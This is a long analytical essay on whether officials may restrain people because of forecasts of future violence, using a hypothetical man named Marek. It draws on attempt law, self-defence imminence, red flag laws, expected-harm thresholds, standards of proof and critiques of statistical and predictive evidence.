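| Preparation | He has bought ammunition and learned when his partner comes home | Whether to set out |
| Attempt | He is on his way with the gun, or waiting at the house | Whether to turn back |
| Harm | He has fired | Whether to call an ambulance |

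According to UC Davis Health (2022), at least two-thirds of mass attackers alarm relatives, colleagues or others beforehand, so as many as a third may give no warning that anyone notices. Threats are also far more common than attacks. According to unpublished research that UC Davis Health cites, about 130,000 Californians know someone who has threatened mass violence.

A person at a later stage is not always more likely to cause harm. Marek could have a 0.99 probability of killing before he has thought of it, while a drunk who shouts a threat in a pub may have a probability of 0.001. Officials need to know both the probability and the stage, because the probability measures the danger and the stage shows what the person has done to lose his grounds for objecting to restraint.

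### Where preparation becomes an attempt

Criminal courts have used several tests for when preparation becomes an attempt. In *R v Eagleton* (1855), English judges asked whether the defendant had done the last act that he himself needed to do to commit the crime. Under this test, Marek would be guilty of attempted murder only once he pulled the trigger, and officers who stopped him a second earlier could not charge him with it.

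Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *8.1 Attempt* explains that judges applying a proximity test measure how much the defendant still had to do. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man who was carrying a payroll. Police followed the men and arrested them before they found him. New York's highest court overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not come dangerously close to robbing anyone. English law now requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which can be just as demanding. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school's toilets with a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil.

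The Model Penal Code's "substantial step" test depends on how much the person has already done. The step must be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose" (Open Casebook, *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*). Searching for the intended victim can be enough, so Rizzo would probably have lost his appeal under the Code. The premise, according to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, is that someone who takes such a step on purpose is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if the crime is still some way off. Federal courts that use a similar test still exclude early conduct. The Sixth Circuit's model jury instructions, *Chapter 5.00 Attempts*, state that merely preparing to commit a crime is not a substantial step.

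If Marek sets out armed and means to kill, he has probably taken a substantial step, but a court that followed *Rizzo* might not find an attempt until he neared the house. A forecast would not replace the act under either test, however high the predicted probability.

A less common test, called probable desistance, comes closer to a forecast. Judges decide whether the defendant had gone so far that he would probably not have turned back on his own. They have usually had to guess, because they have no records of how often people turn back at each point. Marek's forecaster does have a figure for men who set out armed, nine in ten of whom go on to kill.

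### Turning back

The earlier the law treats conduct as an attempt, the more a person needs a way to avoid liability if he changes his mind. A man who follows his intended victim all afternoon and then goes home ashamed has not committed an attempt under the last-act test, but he has under the Code unless he can use its defence of renunciation.

The Code limits that defence to people who change their minds. Giving up is not voluntary if the reason is a new risk of getting caught or an unexpected obstacle, and it is not complete if the person is only waiting for a better day or has chosen a similar victim. Marek has no defence if he drives home because he sees a guard at the house, but he has one if he does so because an old friend phones and talks him out of the killing. The guard may protect the partner just as well without giving Marek a reason to reject the killing.

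A defence of abandonment also gives a man who has begun an attempt a reason to stop, because he can still escape conviction. Critics reply that he may already have terrified his victim, and that juries will struggle to tell remorse from fear of being caught. English law has no such defence to an attempt, so a judge can only reduce the sentence.

### Crimes of pure preparation

The British terrorism offence that Zedner criticises lets the state step in even earlier, since buying a map can be a crime if the buyer intends an attack. The act itself need not be evidence of that intent. When it isn't, as with a map, prosecutors have to rely on other evidence of what the buyer was thinking, such as his messages, reading and friendships. Jurors may infer too much from this evidence, particularly if they find the defendant's views repellent.

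The offence also leaves little room for a change of mind. Someone who buys the map on Monday and abandons the plan on Tuesday is already guilty. He would have to rely on prosecutors not to charge him, which gives them a great deal of power. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court discussed Britain's broad definition of terrorism and warned that writing very wide laws and trusting prosecutors to use them sparingly risks undermining the rule of law.

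The best argument for these offences is practical. If a man carries a bomb onto a train, officers who challenge him may cause an explosion, so the last safe moment to step in may come while he is still buying chemicals. The argument is much weaker for a man with a map and no materials, because the police can watch him until he tries to get some.

### Imminence in self-defence

Private people who use force to protect themselves usually have to wait longer than the police. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the law generally allows lethal self-defence only against imminent harm, usually measured in minutes, and describes imminence as a rough proxy for necessity. Someone with a week's warning can normally leave town or call the police, so he has no need to kill anyone. (OpenAI has used the word "imminent" in its own test for reporting users to the police.)

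But a proxy can fail. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues roughly as follows:

1. Self-defence permits force that a person needs in order to stop an unlawful attack.
2. Sometimes a person can stop an attack only by acting before it is imminent.
3. In those cases, the imminence requirement forbids the only defence available.
4. So the law should drop the requirement and keep necessity.

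*State v. Norman* is a well-known hard case. A student essay on Law in Contemporary Society, a Columbia Law School site, says that Ms Norman's husband abused her throughout their 25-year marriage and forced her into prostitution. She shot him while he slept. The court refused to let the jury consider self-defence, saying that doing so would "legalize the opportune killing of abusive husbands" on the basis of speculation about future assaults. An accurate forecast would meet the court's objection about speculation, but it would not show that she had no other way out, as her defenders usually argue.

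Ferzan (2004), in *Defending Imminence*, holds that the imminence requirement matters in itself. She argues that self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, and that imminence is the act that makes someone an aggressor. Without that act, there is only a potential threat, however much the defender needs to respond. She warns that if need alone were enough, the same reasoning could justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, also denies that imminence is merely a proxy for need, but on the political ground that people may use private force only when institutions cannot protect them.

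Suppose the forecast for Marek is 0.99, the police refuse to help, and the partner can survive only by shooting him on the first day, before Marek has thought of killing. If imminence is a proxy for necessity, the partner may shoot. Under Ferzan's view, the partner may not, since Marek has not attacked anyone or begun to. Bakircioglu's reason is less useful here because institutions have already failed the partner.

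The disagreement over why imminence is required also affects what officials may do. If imminence is only a proxy for necessity, accurate forecasts could replace it, because officials would know whether they could safely wait. If it marks the start of aggression, better forecasting cannot replace it. If the requirement exists to reserve force for institutions such as the police, it does not restrict the police as it restricts private individuals. Ferzan's later account of liability lets the state step in before an attack is imminent, but it still requires conduct.

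### Taking guns away after a threat

In more than twenty American states, a judge can order someone to give up his guns before he has committed any crime. These extreme risk protection orders, made under what are often called red flag laws, mostly respond to stated intentions. Everytown, which campaigns for such laws, counts at least 84,003 petitions from 1999 to 2025 in *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, nearly all since the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

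In California, the police, close relatives, roommates and some colleagues can ask for an order. A judge may grant a temporary order of up to 21 days without hearing from the person. The person can then contest it at a hearing, after which a final order can last up to five years. *Extreme risk protection orders and firearm violence* (Rochford and Ashok, 2026) compares the rules in ten states. For a temporary order, eight of the ten require no more than reasonable or probable cause. For a final order, seven require clear and convincing evidence, and three require only that the danger is more likely than not. The petitioner has to prove that the person is dangerous. Since a person can be dangerous without being likely to kill anyone, even clear and convincing proof is compatible with a probability of murder far below 0.30.

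The hearing is also less equal than the rules suggest. Pear, Schleimer and colleagues studied the court files of 679 Californians who received orders between 2016 and 2019 (*Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order*, 2026). Police brought 98% of the cases. Petitioners had a lawyer at 76% of the hearings, while the people facing the orders had one at 16%. About 78% of the hearings ended in a final order, sometimes by agreement.

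Gun-rights groups object most to temporary orders. In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply a federal ban on gun possession by drug users to a man whose only offence was using marijuana, and criticised the ban for disarming people without any prior process. AmmoLand's *Supreme Court's Hemani Ruling Spells Doom for Unlawful Red Flag Laws* (2026) argues that temporary orders have the same defect. The comparison is imperfect because the drug ban applied automatically, whereas a judge examines evidence about one person before issuing a temporary order, although the judge has heard only one side.

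#### Two recent cases

A judge who hears both sides may find little evidence that a threat was serious. In June 2026, a school district in New York sought a "red flag" order against a 13-year-old who had told another pupil, "I can't wait to shoot up the school." It also asked for a warrant to search both parents' homes at any hour without knocking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Judge Rejects School's Request for "Red Flag" Order Against 13-Year-Old* (2026) reprints parts of the decision. The boy's father was a licensed gun dealer, but deputies had confirmed that he kept his guns locked away. None of the boy's 26 other disciplinary referrals that year described a physical threat. State law already barred the boy from having a gun, so an order would have added nothing, and the judge refused it. By then, deputies had taken him to hospital for a psychiatric evaluation without telling his parents.

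An order can also restrict someone whom nobody expects to be violent. Davis Vanguard's *California Appeals Court Upholds Firearm Surrender Orders after Mass Shooting Threats* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California appeal court upheld a three-year order against a father whose son had threatened a school. The father lost his guns because of what his son might do, but the court also had a reason to hold him responsible, since he had failed to keep the guns away from his son, who was under a lifetime gun ban. The court found that nothing milder would have worked.

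#### Whether the orders prevent violence against others

The evidence is better for suicide than for violence against others. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, estimate that 22 orders prevent one suicide, but nobody has a comparable figure for murder.

Most of the Californians whom Pear and Schleimer studied had threatened other people. Among those who had threatened only others, the rate of arrest for violence was 71% lower while the order lasted than in the six months before it. Officers seek orders when people are in crisis, and many crises pass, so without a comparison group Pear and colleagues cannot say how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The fall was about the same whether or not the files recorded that anyone had removed guns. Perhaps the records were incomplete, or the court appearance sobered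 people, or the orders made little difference. In Washington State, the share of people arrested rose slightly while orders were in force, from 18% to 19.5%.

State-level results are no clearer. Rochford and Ashok compared each state with a weighted mixture of states that had no such law. Shootings fell in Massachusetts and Rhode Island but did not detectably change in Florida, Oregon, Vermont or Washington. The estimated reduction in Massachusetts is hard to believe. Over four years it adds up to about 23 incidents per million residents, or some 160 shootings in a state of seven million people, yet Massachusetts had only 44 petitions. Rochford and Ashok suggest that spending on other violence-prevention programmes may explain some or all of the decline.

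Two studies have estimated how Florida's red flag law affected gun homicides. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Red Flag Laws May Reduce the Growing Burden of Firearm Homicides* describes one that linked the law to an 11% fall from 2019 to 2021. *Firearm mortality and firearm injury hospitalisation in Florida* (2026) estimates that the rate was 14% lower than expected without the law, but the difference was not statistically significant. Although the estimates are similar, the later result shows how uncertain they are.

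Most people who received orders think they themselves were harmless. Pear, Knoepke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 of them in California for *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders*. Two thought the order had prevented violence at least to some extent, one was unsure, and most of the rest said the threat had never been serious. They had obvious reasons to say so, and only about one in seven of those who could be reached agreed to an interview. Still, some described harms well beyond losing a gun. One woman said landlords and an employer had turned her down because of a temporary order that a judge later threw out.

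Another man had threatened to kill his former wife's boyfriend. He said that the order at first made him angrier and that he could easily have bought another gun, but that it eventually made him change course. None of the 24 remembered anyone offering them help as part of the process.

If Marek told a friend that he meant to kill his partner, an order taking away his gun for a few weeks would be a reasonable early response, and it would leave him free to give up the plan. If he had said and done nothing, a judge would have only the forecast, and these laws were written for cases with evidence beyond a forecast.

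### A thousand people in Marek's position

Acting early usually stops more harm but also affects more harmless people. *The Limits of Self-Defense* describes one way to weigh these effects. On its "trade-off" interpretation, the necessary defence is the one with the morally best balance between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, given each option's chance of success. A gentler option can therefore be right even if it is slightly less likely to work.

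Of 1,000 people with Marek's forecast of 0.30, 333 will set out armed on the last day if nobody interferes, and 300 of those will kill. Suppose that detaining everyone on the first day prevents 99% of the killings and that stopping people at the door prevents 97%. Both rates are invented.

| | Detain all 1,000 on the first day | Stop the 333 who set out armed |
|---|---|---|
| Killings that still happen | 3 | 9 |
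| People held who would not have killed | 700 | 33 |

If officials wait, six more people die and 667 harmless people avoid a month in custody, or about 111 people for each life lost. The 33 people whom officers wrongly stop have set out armed, so they have a weaker complaint than the other 667. Someone who thinks saving one life justifies jailing 111 harmless people for a month should still prefer early detention. Many people would reject that trade, especially if officials could spend the same money on more officers at the door.

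The formula is simple. If *p* is the forecast, *q* is the share who reach the late stage, and *e* and *l* are the success rates of early and late action, then

harmless people spared per extra death = (1 − *q*) / (*p*(*e* − *l*)).

The result depends heavily on *l*. With everything else unchanged:

| Success at the door | Killings if officers wait | Extra killings from waiting | Harmless people spared per extra killing |
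|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9 | 6 | 111 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| 70% | 90 | 87 | 8 |
| 20% | 240 | 237 | 3 |

So an official who wants to wait must know how well the late measure works, and should not assume 97%. He must also be able to tell when people set out. That could mean watching all 1,000 for a month, which is a serious intrusion on the 667 who never leave home with a gun. A superintelligence might be able to wait longer than human officers, but its watching would also be an intrusion.

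The 99% figure for early detention holds only if nobody kills after release, but a man detained for a month may come out angrier than he went in. If officers instead stop him at the door, they may have enough evidence to charge him with an attempt, and a court could then hold him for much longer than a month.

A better forecast makes waiting less attractive. Suppose each of the 1,000 people has a forecast of 0.99, and 995 of them set out. Waiting then spares five harmless people but leads to about 20 more deaths. Anyone who still wants officers to wait needs a reason other than these numbers, such as the value of giving people a chance to desist.

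Officials can also use a mild measure early and save the forceful one for later. If a conversation on the first day persuaded a third of those who would have set out, then 222 would still set out, and 200 of them would kill if nobody stopped them. Stopping them at the door with 97% success would leave six killings and 22 people wrongly held. That is three more killings than if officials detained everybody, but 678 fewer harmless people in custody.

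### Harms with no late point to stop them

A person who has grown a pathogen could hide it in a pocket and release it on any train, so officers who wait might stop him only 20% of the time. Of 1,000 such people, each with a 0.30 probability of acting, early detention would leave three releases and waiting would leave 240. Waiting would be hard to defend, because if each release killed 1,000 people, it would lead to 237,000 more deaths while sparing 667 people a month in custody.

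The same reasoning leads to a much less comfortable result at low probabilities. Suppose each of the 1,000 people has a 0.001 chance of releasing the pathogen. Detaining them all would, on average, confine 999 harmless people and prevent about 990 deaths. That is about one harmless person confined for each life saved, compared with 111 for each additional life in Marek's case. An official who follows this reasoning would therefore refuse to detain Marek on the first day, when his probability is 0.30, but would detain a stranger whose probability is 0.001.

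There is good reason to distrust that conclusion, because the forecast of one in a thousand could be far too high. If the true figure is one in a million, detaining the same 1,000 people would prevent about one death on average. Releases of deadly pathogens are so rare that it would be hard to tell whether a forecast is accurate or a thousand times too high. Because a release could kill many people, any error in the forecast leads to a much larger error in the estimate of deaths prevented.

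Officials can partly avoid the problem by creating a late point to step in where none existed. For example, laboratories can lock up dangerous samples and require two people to open the store, and companies that make DNA can screen what customers order. These forms of practical preclusion also force a determined person to do something visible, such as lying about who he is to get an order through. That lie would be evidence of his purpose and could make him liable to restraint.

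Even if such controls raised the late success rate to 90%, waiting would still allow 27 more releases than early detention among 1,000 people at 0.30. For a harm this large, officials should therefore act earlier than they would with Marek, but they could start by searching the laboratory and taking away the cultures, without detaining anyone. For a harmless researcher, this would be unpleasant and take some time.

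## Setting the level of confidence

Officials need a confidence threshold for each measure, no matter how early they plan to act. They can set one by comparing the expected harm of acting with the expected harm of doing nothing.

Let *p* be the forecast probability that the person will act if no one intervenes, and *H* the size of the harm. Let *e* be the chance that the measure stops the harm, *w* the wrong it does to someone who would not have acted, and *r* the burden it places on someone who would have. *H*, *w* and *r* must be on the same scale, for example with one death as the unit.

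1. If officials do nothing, the expected cost is *pH*.
2. If they intervene, the expected cost is *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. The first term is the harm that gets through anyway, and the other two are the costs to people who would have acted and to people who would not.
3. Intervening therefore costs less than doing nothing when

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *eH* − *r*).

The simplest cases assume that the measure always works (*e* = 1) and that its cost to would-be offenders doesn't count (*r* = 0).

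| Weights | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful detention counts ten times as heavily as the harm | 10/11, or about 0.91 | Officials may not detain Marek even at 0.90 |
| A wrongful brief stop counts a tenth as heavily as the harm | 1/11, or about 0.09 | Officials may stop Marek at 0.30 |
| The harm is a million times the wrong | About one in a million | Officials may restrain almost anyone |

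Both assumptions make intervention look better than it is. If a brief stop works only half the time, its threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6. Setting *r* to zero assumes that intervention does not wrong a man who would have killed. Ferzan could accept that about someone officers stop at the door, but on the first day even the future killers have done nothing. If detention wronged them as much as everyone else, and each wrong counted ten times as heavily as the harm, no probability would be high enough to justify detention.

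### How much a wrongful month counts

A better forecaster can improve *p*, but people still have to choose *w*. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, a survey of 26 judges about short-term psychiatric commitment, notes wide agreement that setting the threshold is a matter of policy, not science.

Researchers can at least ask people how they compare the two kinds of harm. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* describes pilot studies in which most people said they would rather spend three days in hospital against their will than face an attacker with a knife, though a substantial minority preferred the attack. On the simplest version of the formula, the threshold for three days' confinement is below one half by the majority's answer and above it by the minority's, so any single legal threshold will conflict with one group's preference.

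Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, conclude that even short periods in jail do grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them. They think no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, in The Appeal, proposes that legislators write down what probability of what harm, over what period, is enough to detain someone, and Marek's forecast includes a probability, a harm and a period.

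The formula can also be solved for *w*. At a probability of 0.30, it favours detaining Marek unless a wrongful month in custody counts for more than three-sevenths of a death. Few people would rate a month that highly if they considered only the suffering. Anyone who would still leave him free must either include something else in *w*, perhaps the idea that it is worse for officials to jail an innocent man than to fail to stop somebody else's crime, or believe that some objections to detention don't belong in a calculation. If a guard is already at the partner's door, the formula favours adding detention only if a wrongful month counts for less than a forty-ninth of a death.

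### Very large harms and fixed minimums

When the possible harm is enormous, the formula allows detention on a strangely low probability. If a man might release a pathogen that would kill a million people, and a month of wrongful detention counts as much as one death, officials may detain him on a probability of about one in a million, a threshold that nearly everyone who works in a microbiology laboratory might meet.

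One reply is to set a fixed minimum probability, so that officials may never detain anyone whose probability of causing the harm is below, say, 0.05, however great the harm. Without a minimum, an official who wants to detain somebody can lower the threshold by exaggerating the predicted harm. Raising the predicted toll from a thousand deaths to a million lowers the threshold about a thousandfold, though nobody has learned anything new about the suspect. A minimum also keeps officials from acting on tiny probabilities, which are the hardest to check.

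But a fixed minimum can allow great harm. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.04 probability of releasing a pathogen that would kill 1,000 others. On average there would be 40 releases and 40,000 deaths, yet officials could not detain any of the 1,000. If one person's probability rose to 0.06, they could detain him, although he would be only slightly more dangerous than the rest.

Officials could soften this by setting a separate minimum for each measure. They might require a probability of 0.05 to detain someone and 0.01 to search a laboratory, but set no minimum for practical preclusion, such as locks on the sample store, because it singles nobody out. They could then search all 1,000 laboratories. If the searches failed, defenders of the minimums would have to accept the deaths or allow an exception for catastrophes. An exception would again tempt officials to exaggerate, so someone other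 than the official who wants to use it should decide when it applies.

The formula also treats *w* as fixed, which is reasonable when officials detain a few people. But if they detained half a city, families would lose everyone who earned a wage, hospitals would lose their staff, and those still free would fear being detained next. Each further detention would do more damage than the last, so a threshold that suits one suspect may be far too low as a general policy.

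### A thousand mistakes in a million

Suppose a superintelligence intervenes a million times and is right in 99.9% of those cases (this is its positive predictive value). It would wrong 1,000 people. Human officials who intervened 100 times and were right 90% of the time would wrong ten. The superintelligence's error rate is a hundred times lower, but it wrongs a hundred times as many people because it intervenes ten thousand times as often.

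A defender of the system can point to the 999,000 interventions that would have been correctly targeted, which is a strong answer if they prevent murders. The 1,000 people wrongly targeted would still need a way to appeal and some compensation, and they may struggle to find anyone who believes them because the system is almost always right.

Low thresholds produce far more mistakes. The formula allows brief stops on forecasts just above 1/11 because each harmless person stopped would lose only a few minutes. But if officers made a million such stops, about 909,000 of the people they stopped would be harmless.

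The mistakes may also fall mostly on the same people. Purves argues in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* that a forecast can be accurate and unbiased and still lead to unfair policing. If crime really is concentrated in certain Black neighbourhoods in the United States, an accurate system will send more patrols there, and innocent residents will face more stops, searches and mistaken arrests than innocent people elsewhere. Even if these residents also gain most from any fall in crime, Purves argues, that benefit cannot justify the burden if they have good reason to refuse the benefit, as many Black Americans may, given their experience of the police.

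### What courts require

American law already asks for more certainty before more serious measures. Courts mostly avoid attaching percentages to its standards, but their order is clear.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop by police | Specific facts that point to crime |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | A fair probability |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | More likely than not |
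| Clear and convincing evidence | Indefinite psychiatric commitment | Highly probable |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | No reasonable doubt remains |

Even the lowest standard allows police to act before a crime. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a detective's search for weapons after he watched two men repeatedly walk past a shop and look in its window, and suspected they were planning a robbery.

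The formula helps to explain the order, since a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful stop. A threshold of 0.5 implies that wrongful intervention and wrongful inaction are equally bad, 0.75 implies that wrongful intervention is three times as bad, and 0.95 implies that it is nineteen times as bad. But the law departs from the formula in one important way, because its standards work like fixed minimums. Police need probable cause to arrest someone whether the crime is murder or shoplifting, while the formula would require much less evidence for murder.

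The U.S. Supreme Court explained how it chooses among the higher standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). After Frank Addington was arrested for threatening his mother, she asked a court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit him, while Addington wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence, reasoning that someone who could lose his liberty should not bear the risk of a mistake equally with the state.

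The Court gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove danger to that standard. Doctors and relatives can notice a wrongful commitment later and correct it. A seriously ill person whom a court wrongly releases may also suffer from going without treatment.

These reasons are weaker in Marek's case. He isn't ill, so he loses nothing by staying free. A month may pass before anyone finishes reviewing his detention, though a forecaster could update its figure daily. If the forecaster were as good as its designers hoped, officials also couldn't argue that danger is impossible to prove. Someone could therefore accept the Court's reasoning about Addington and still demand stronger proof before Marek is detained. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the Court should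 have required proof beyond reasonable doubt even for psychiatric patients.

The Court also admitted that no study had directly tested whether jurors understand the differences between the standards, and that the differences might matter little in practice. Vague wording leaves room for that uncertainty, but once a forecaster supplies a number, somebody has to decide whether "clear and convincing" means 0.70 or 0.80. The answer determines whether a man with a forecast of 0.75 goes free.

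### Proving a risk and proving a harm

A standard of proof applies to a particular claim, and that claim may itself include a probability. "Marek poses a substantial risk of killing his partner" describes his present situation, so it can be true even if he never hurts anybody. If the probability that he will kill his partner is 0.30, officials could prove this claim beyond reasonable doubt, even though the prediction "Marek will kill his partner" would probably be false.

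American commitment laws mostly use claims of the second kind. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* lists phrases from various laws and model rules, including "dangerous", "likely to cause harm to others" and "a substantial risk of serious bodily harm". The wording matters at least as much as the standard of proof. Suppose a law requires clear and convincing evidence, which a judge takes to mean a probability of 0.75, that a man is more likely than not to be violent. If he poses no danger when that claim is false, the judge could follow the law and detain him even though the overall probability of violence could be as low as 0.75 × 0.50, or about 0.38.

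In *Addington*, the Court contrasted civil commitment with a criminal trial, where the basic question is whether the accused did what the prosecution alleges. A past act leaves evidence such as witnesses and fingerprints. There is no such evidence of a future decision, and if the person could still decide either way, perhaps the most anyone can prove is a risk.

Officials can also doubt the forecaster. Suppose it gives Marek a probability of 0.99, they are 80% confident that it is working properly, and he poses almost no danger if it isn't. They should then use about 0.79 in the formula, which is below the 10/11 threshold. With a forecast of 0.99, they would need to be about 92% confident in the forecaster to reach that threshold.

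### Statistics and free choice

Raising the required confidence from 0.90 to 0.999 would protect more harmless people, but some philosophers of law object to the kind of evidence behind the number. In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik gives the example of a man on trial for a crime with an illegal firearm. Prosecutors want to tell the court that such crimes are common in his neighbourhood. Most people think the court shouldn't hear this, even as one small part of the case. Pundik contrasts such predictive evidence with traces left by a past event, such as fingerprints. A killing that hasn't happened cannot leave traces, so all evidence that Marek will kill is predictive.

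There are several explanations of what is wrong with such evidence. *Sense and "sensitivity"* finds it inferior because it lacks sensitivity, which means roughly that it would have been the same even if the accused were innocent. The neighbourhood's crime rate would have been almost the same if this resident had stayed at home. Marek's lawsuit and gun also lack sensitivity, since he would have both even if he were going to do nothing, while a written plan is more sensitive. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* argues on moral grounds that a state which relies on statistics alone takes too little care to avoid wrongly harming innocent people, and so leaves everyone less secure.

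Wasserman (1991), in *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability*, bases the objection on the individuality and autonomy of the person on trial. Pundik also looks for an explanation beyond accuracy. If an inference were simply too weak to show what someone did, he argues, it would be too weak to show what someone will do, yet people accept such inferences when they make predictions. His own explanation runs roughly as follows:

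1. To infer a person's conduct from his traits or his group, one must assume that some cause links them to that conduct.
2. If a cause outside his control produced the conduct, he did not act freely.
3. He is culpable only if he acted freely.
4. So a court that uses the inference to convict him treats the same act as both unfree and free.

In one of Pundik's examples, radiation gives Richard blotches on his skin and an irresistible urge to attack people. Hospital staff who see the blotches can reasonably restrain him. But if someone attacked a stranger before Richard arrived, a court should not use the blotches to convict him, because they are evidence of his guilt only if the radiation made him attack, which would excuse him. In Stephen's case, the radiation produces the urge only 80% of the time. Pundik argues that if the radiation made Stephen attack, he wasn't free, and if it didn't,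 the blotches are no evidence against him.

This argument gives Marek less protection than it first seems to. Officials who restrain him without blaming him don't contradict themselves, any more than the hospital staff do. On Pundik's account, a highly predictable Marek resembles an ill person, whom the state may confine because he isn't responsible for the danger. The argument does protect Marek after officers stop him at the door, because it implies that prosecutors should prove his intention from what he did and wrote, and leave the forecast out.

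Pundik goes further and suggests that criminal courts implicitly treat a free action as having no probability at all. He imagines a man, Broyer, standing outside a bank with strong reasons both to rob it and to walk away. If his choice is free in this sense, even an all-knowing bystander couldn't estimate how likely he is to rob it. If Marek will face the same kind of choice, the 0.30 doesn't measure anything and officials have no *p* to put into the formula.

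A good record of calibration would be hard to reconcile with this view, because it would suggest that the predicted probabilities reflect something real. Pundik could answer that the people who killed at the predicted rate weren't acting freely, but then the forecaster's success would show that many murderers are not to blame. He acknowledges that even most libertarians about free will accept that free actions have probabilities. He later argues in *Predictive Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2023) that criminal law should treat people as unpredictably free even if they aren't.

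Refusing to use statistics can also be unjust to victims. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, discusses lawsuits over harmful drugs and industrial negligence in which any of several companies might have caused the injury and no evidence shows which did. If courts insist on individual evidence, the injured person may get nothing, so Ross thinks courts should sometimes assign liability on statistics alone. Marek's partner could make a similar complaint if officials ignored an accurate forecast because it was the wrong kind of evidence. But Ross's cases concern civil liability for injuries that have already happened, and the partner's complaint supports giving him a guard more clearly than locking Marek up.

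### Automata or instruments

In *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, Daniel Susser (2021) sees the problem as one of profiling. He points out that systems which rate named people usually compare them with past offenders on things like age, job history and acquaintances. Susser thinks such a system ties a person to a past he can't change. The person comes under suspicion without having done anything suspicious, and he can't clear himself by behaving well.

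Susser holds that being a moral agent partly means being able to surprise people who predict what you will do. He argues that officials who intervene punitively because of a forecast face a dilemma. If they are sure they are right, they treat the person as a machine. If they admit they may be wrong but think the gamble worthwhile, they use that person for other people's benefit.

The second half of the dilemma is more persuasive in Marek's case. At a probability of 0.30, officials would be detaining him for his partner's safety while knowing that he is probably harmless. The first half is weaker, because Marek's choice can still be his own even if officials foresee it. So a probability alone, whether high or low, can't show whether officials are respecting him as an agent. That also depends on whether they tell him the forecast, listen to his answer and leave him as much freedom as they safely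 can.

Susser proposes giving the forecasts to social workers and counsellors instead of the police. Their main duty is to the person they are helping, so they would see someone on the list as needing help. If the forecast were wrong, a harmless man would have received an offer of help he didn't need. The formula's *w* would therefore be close to zero, and a visit could be worthwhile even at a very low probability.

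This works well for a man who may get into fights or start stealing over the next few years. It works less well for a forecast that he will murder a named victim within thirty days. A social worker who believed the 0.30 forecast could hardly keep it from the partner, and if Marek refused to see her, she would probably ring the police, who would then have the forecast after all. People might also learn to avoid social workers. Susser accepts that his proposal would have drawbacks.

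### The presumption of harmlessness

In American law, the presumption of innocence formally protects people only in court, once they face a charge. Susser draws on the work of Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle to argue that it also sets a moral limit on what the state may assume about anyone. Applied to the future, it becomes a presumption of harmlessness, under which officials need adequate grounds before they may treat Marek as someone who will hurt people.

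The effect of a presumption of harmlessness depends on what can defeat it. If a sufficiently high forecast is enough, the presumption only puts the burden of proof on the state, which will meet that burden more often as forecasts improve. If only a person's own conduct can defeat the presumption, even a forecast of 0.99 is not enough. This stronger version resembles Walen's presumption of obedience, but Walen lets the state weigh the advantages and disadvantages of short detentions, while a strict presumption of harmlessness would forbid even those.

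Like trust in Marek, the stronger version is hard to sustain as a belief at 0.99, but it makes sense as a rule about how to treat people. Jurors may suspect that a man is guilty and still have to acquit him if the prosecution hasn't proved it. Officials could believe the forecast, post a guard and talk to Marek, yet refuse to detain him until he acts.

Another question is whether the presumption should protect people awaiting trial less than everyone else. In an article on bail, Mayson challenges the usual assumption that a pending charge removes a defendant's protection against preventive restraint. Prosecutors haven't yet proved the charge, and it may be only weak evidence of what the defendant will do next. If she is right, a state that detains defendants because of a 0.30 risk of violence has to explain why it may not detain Marek for the same risk. It could respond by detaining fewer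 defendants. The same objection would apply to the Court's reasoning in *Salerno*, since the law the Court upheld there applies only to people already under arrest.

### Evidence that works only in an unjust society

Another test is why the evidence predicts harm. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare a system that sends police to places with a history of crime with one that uses evenly spaced cameras to find crimes in progress. Both may send officers to the same poor neighbourhoods. They argue that the first is more troubling because past crime often predicts future crime there only as a result of segregation and neglect, whereas a camera would show who attacked whom even in a just society.

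To apply Loi and colleagues' test, one identifies the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome and asks whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, one imagines a similar society without the injustice. The evidence passes if it would still predict the outcome in that society. If it fails, they say the state should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their liberty, but they don't forbid its use.

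A message in which Marek plans the killing would pass, since such a message would indicate danger in any society. His postcode would probably fail. His arrest record might also fail, if police had arrested people like him more readily than others or if injustice had created the pressures that led to his offences. An official could ask the forecaster to recalculate the figure without the evidence that fails. If the figure fell from 0.30 to 0.04, most of the case against Marek would rest on wrongs committed by other people.

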